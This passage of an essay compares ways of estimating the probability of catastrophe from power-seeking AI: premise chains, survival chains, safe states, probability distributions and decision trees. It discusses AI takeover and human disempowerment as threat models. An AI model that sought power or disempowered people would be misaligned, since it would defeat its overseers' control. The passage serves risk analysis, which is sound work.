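Even the agreement is only approximate. The first two numbers in the short version multiply to 22.8%, so the last would have to be at least about 23% to match the 5.1% from the six premises. It should be a little higher still, because the short version also covers catastrophes that happen without strong incentives or a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith wrote 20%. The difference changes the total by only half a percentage point, but it suggests that he was choosing numbers to the nearest five or ten points, even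 while checking them against each other.

Rewording could still be a useful test if someone new to the argument did it. Carlsmith wanted to guard against people who give a low probability to any claim they read because they think skepticism is a virtue. Suppose such a person gives 40% to every premise. With the three premises worded as steps towards catastrophe, the risk is 40% × 40% × 40% = 6.4%. With the survival wording, each way of avoiding catastrophe gets 40%, so the risk is 60% × 60% × 60% = 21.6%, and the difference between the two results would reveal the person's habit.

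But the same test doesn't detect a preference for middling numbers. Someone who gives 50% to every step gets a risk of 12.5% with either wording, because in both versions catastrophe happens only if every step goes wrong. Soares made this objection to the appendix in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

### A chain of requirements for survival

Soares suggested building a separate argument in which survival requires several things to go right. In his example, humanity is alive in 2070 only if people have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to look suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these weren't his own numbers.

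Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. People could also survive until 2070 simply because nobody can build the dangerous systems by then. Carlsmith gave that a 35% chance in 2021, which alone is more than Soares's 22.5%.

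The 22.5% is a lower bound on survival, just as Carlsmith's 5.1% is a lower bound on catastrophe. Someone who accepted both calculations would still have to divide the remaining 72% between the two outcomes. To reach a 95% chance of survival, they would have to believe that humanity survives about 94% of the time even when at least one of Soares's three conditions fails. They might accept that if they think the conditions are merely helpful, but not if they think the conditions are close to essential.

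This comparison is a fairer test than the rewording in Carlsmith's appendix because a preference for middling numbers now affects both sides. If a person gives 50% to every step, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6% under Carlsmith's six premises, and the probability of survival is 12.5% under Soares's three conditions. These add up to only 14%, so the person can see that the two arguments leave out most possible futures and has to think about where those belong. With the rewording, the probabilities of catastrophe and survival always add up to 100%, however poor the numbers are.

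The method doesn't show which chain is better. A pessimist can make survival look hopeless by adding requirements for it, and an optimist can make catastrophe look far-fetched by adding premises. In both cases, the remedy is to ask what happens when a step fails.

### Reaching a safe state

Lifland thought Carlsmith's framing led readers to estimates that are too low. He wanted them to ask how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compared this to a strategy board game, where good players aim for positions from which they will probably win. For AI, that might mean the leading developers have agreed to slow down, safe AI tools monitor for dangerous systems, and researchers have time to work on alignment.

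Lifland thought Carlsmith's framing made it easy to forget how many developers there might be. A reader of the six premises tends to picture one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would take over. But stopping that system isn't enough if another developer can build a similar one next year. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that people fail to contain a dangerous system. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one failure is 55%. If people reach a safe state after five years, the chance is about 10%, though someone who considers only a typical year will find the danger small in both cases.

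Carlsmith replied that the chance of a really good future is too broad for his report, since it also depends on whether people misuse aligned AI, on risks unrelated to AI, and on whether civilization ends up mediocre. He accepted that people need to reach a state where nobody deploys systems that would disempower humanity, and that his report could have emphasized this more. Lifland answered that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states are stable enough to prevent them.

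Lifland's question corrects an oversight, but it can also produce a long list of requirements for safety, which has the same problem as Soares's chain. The 2070 deadline also limits the correction. If dangerous systems arrive in 2065 and people survive the next five years, a later catastrophe doesn't count in Carlsmith's estimate, even if people are no closer to a safe state by 2070.

### Routes that fall outside the premises

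Carlsmith allowed a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Readers can use his probabilities to calculate how likely each premise is to be the first to fail, and so check whether that allowance is large enough.

| First premise to fail | Probability | How AI might still take power |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are not feasible | 35% | Systems that fall short of the APS definition seek power |
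| 2. Incentives are not strong | 13% | Someone builds an APS system anyway, perhaps out of scientific curiosity |
| 3. Alignment is not much harder | 31% | People mishandle a fairly easy problem, or release an unattractive system by accident |
| 4. Damage stays below $1 trillion | 7% | AI systems outgrow human institutions without damaging much |

These cases add up to about 86%. If premise 5 or 6 is the first to fail, there is no catastrophe of this kind, more or less by definition. Carlsmith's one or two percentage points therefore imply an average risk of about 1% to 2% across the listed cases. That seems reasonable for the first row, because systems too weak or too simple to count as APS would have trouble taking over the world. A risk that low is harder to defend for the third row. If people mishandled a fairly easy alignment problem badly enough to lose control 5% of the time, that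 row alone would add 1.6 points.

The third row also matters more now. With premises 1 and 2 each at 95%, as the evidence of 2026 suggests, its probability rises from 31% to 54%, and the same 5% risk adds 2.7 percentage points to the total. Carlsmith wrote that he would feel a lot less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false. That may be right for each premise, but a small risk in half of all cases is still a substantial part of a total as low as 5%.

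Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out the general form of this correction. They separate permanent disasters that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe from those that don't:

P(permanent disaster) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent disaster | catastrophe) + P(permanent disaster without the catastrophe).

Leaving out the last term means assuming it is zero. They include it mainly for gradual disempowerment, which needs no acute disaster. Carlsmith's trillion dollars of damage plays a similar role to their catastrophe, so his chain leaves out the corresponding term.

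They also point out that a conditional probability can rise while the world gets safer. For example, 100 possible futures might each involve a trillion dollars of AI damage, with 40 of them ending in human disempowerment. If better safety work prevents 50 of the recoverable disasters and 10 of those that end in disempowerment, 40 disasters remain, and 30 of them end in disempowerment. The probability of premise 5 rises from 40% to 75%, although the number of futures ending in disempowerment has fallen by a quarter. A high probability for premise 5 therefore indicates high overall risk only if premise 4 is also likely.

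In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone into five groups, according to who intends it: states, other institutions, individuals, AI itself or no one. They note that survival requires preventing all five. Their taxonomy covers more than Carlsmith's subject, since most of the routes don't require AI to seek power.

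A list like this is useful for noticing what an argument has missed, but it is easy to misuse for calculating the total risk. Someone who gives each of the five routes a modest-seeming 10% and adds them up gets a 50% chance that nearly everyone dies. Ten routes at 5% each give the same total, and twenty give 100%. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, because people's reluctance to give very low probabilities makes the total for a long list too high. Overlap between routes can inflate it further, because a disaster with two causes may be counted twice.

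The safest way to use the list is to start from the total. Anyone who arrives at 50% using the list should ask whether they would have believed that figure before seeing the five routes and, if not, which route changed their mind.

### Distributions in place of single numbers

Another proposal keeps the chain but replaces each single probability with a range of possible values. Carlsmith tried a rough version of this himself and noted that it missed some of the possible correlations between his premises. The most ambitious attempt is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which the health economist Alex Bates entered in a Future Fund contest. Bates's best estimate of the risk was about 1.6%, far below what most of the people he surveyed believed.

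Bates surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents assumed that AGI would exist at some point and gave probabilities for steps close to Carlsmith's. Bates added a step to exclude cases where someone deliberately gives an AI a catastrophic task. The average answers were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to 18.7%. The respondents' direct estimates of the risk averaged 23%.

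Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilizations. A computer picked a random person's answer to each of the six questions separately, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. One very low answer makes the whole product tiny, and a very high answer to another question can't offset it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

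This lopsided pattern is real and would interest anyone deciding which questions to research. But the 1.6% depends on how Bates averaged the results. He used the *geometric mean of odds*, which multiplies the odds together and takes the appropriate root, so very low results lower it a lot. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 results was about 9.6%.

The ordinary average is the right one for a bet on whether the catastrophe happens. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two jars you draw a ball from. In one jar half the balls are red, and in the other only one in 10,000 is. The chance of drawing red is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 1%. Someone who relied on the 1% figure would accept one cent for a ticket that pays a dollar on red, although the ticket is worth 25 cents.

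Readers raised this objection, and Bates agreed that whether the essay should change anyone's betting odds depended on the choice of average. He defended the geometric mean as a reasonable way to pool different people's forecasts, which is a different task from averaging over possible worlds. He cared more about the spread of results than about either average.

Uncertainty about the premises doesn't in itself reduce the total. If the uncertainties are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

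average of (A × B) = (average of A) × (average of B).

For example, suppose premises A and B each independently have an equal chance of being 20% or 80% likely. The four combinations give products of 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%. Three of the four are below 25%, so in this example we probably live in a low-risk world. But the average of the four is 25%, the same result as using a single estimate of 50% for each premise and multiplying. The single estimates omit only the spread.

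The same rule explains Bates's numbers. His computer drew the answers independently, so the 9.6% must be close to the product of the ordinary averages of the six answers. The 18.7% was higher because Bates had used the geometric mean of odds for each step too, which tends to exceed the ordinary average when most answers are above 50%. The fall from 18.7% to 9.6% therefore comes from changing the average used for each step, and the further fall to 1.6% comes from changing the average used for the results.

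Uncertainty usually raises the total when the premises are positively correlated, as with fast and slow takeoff. Bates's random draws removed any such correlation by mixing a pessimist's answer to one question with an optimist's answer to the next. When he kept each person's six answers together, the ordinary average was about 17%. Distributions therefore help with a chain of premises only if they include the correlations between premises, which are the hard part of the original problem.

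### Branching on shared causes

Carlsmith's idea of turning shared causes into premises is the most promising, because it makes those links part of the argument. In his replies to Soares, he added that such an argument should include the risk that remains when each cause is absent.

A tree can divide the same risk first by the speed of takeoff and then by the quality of the response. The numbers in this sketch are invented and are conditional on people building APS systems before 2070.

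| Takeoff | Response | Chance of this case | Risk in this case | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Poor | 32% | 50% | 16.0% |
| Fast | Competent | 8% | 15% | 1.2% |
| Slow | Poor | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Slow | Competent | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Total | | 100% | | 22.3% |

In this tree, fast takeoff has a 40% chance. The response is competent in a fifth of the fast cases, compared with half of the slow ones, because people have less time to organize. Since the tree includes that link directly, nobody has to remember to adjust a later premise for it, as they do when the calculation averages over takeoff speeds.

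Another advantage of a tree over a chain is that the tree's total is a weighted average of the risks in its final branches, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of those risks. Splitting a case into smaller cases therefore doesn't push the total towards zero the way adding cautious steps to a chain does. Someone who puts the risk in every final branch at 50% will get a total of 50%, however many branches there are.

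That 50% is still only a habit, though, and a tree makes it more dangerous in one respect. The sketch uses a single number for the risk after a fast takeoff and a poor response. That number depends on all the questions in premises 3 to 6, including how hard alignment is and whether AI systems would want power. A person who can't answer those questions separately won't find it easier to answer them together. One could put a short chain inside each branch, but that would mean estimating more numbers. Causes that the tree doesn't name, such as the difficulty of alignment, could also still make the steps in a chain correlated.

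Carlsmith also offered a much shorter tree, based on whether AGI will arrive by 2070 and whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues, who expect disaster if it does, are right. Suppose AGI is 95% likely to arrive and they are 20% likely to be right, and that the risk from AGI is 90% if they are right and 5% if they are wrong. The total risk is then 21%, and more than four fifths of it comes from the case where they are right. This method captures the links between the premises very efficiently, but it relies on a judgment about whom to trust instead of an argument about AI.

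Some recent models use parts of this approach. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) first considers whether transformative AI arrives, then whether it takes over, and then whether its goals suit humanity. This order allows for a benevolent takeover. But the tree has no branch for takeoff speed, and it sets the existential risk from AI without a takeover at zero. Carlsmith's numbers imply about an 8% chance of takeover if APS systems are feasible, but a reader using this tree would have to estimate that chance in one step instead of four.

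*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) divides a catastrophe after a rapid rise in intelligence into six conditions, from the existence of a superintelligent agent to the misuse of its abilities. The transitions between them can be fast (minutes to a couple of weeks) or slow (months to years). A system might therefore become superintelligent in days and still need years to acquire the knowledge or control needed to cause a catastrophe. If so, a single branch for "fast takeoff" is too crude, because people could have a long time to respond after a sudden jump in intelligence.

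*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to a tree with numbers for both speed and response. Its economic model follows three AI companies from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later stage less dangerous. If the companies race, this period takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, they cut research to almost nothing, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance falls to about 6%.

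Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and describes the numbers as an illustration. Gan also tried periods from 9 to 36 months, and with competitive pressure held constant, the risk from racing fell only from 77% to 66%. But for every period, Gan assumed the same 75% risk when companies put half of their computing power into research. The results show how much companies might gain by slowing down together if the danger is that high. They provide no evidence about whether a naturally slow takeoff would be less dangerous to begin with, which a tree that branches first on takeoff speed would need.
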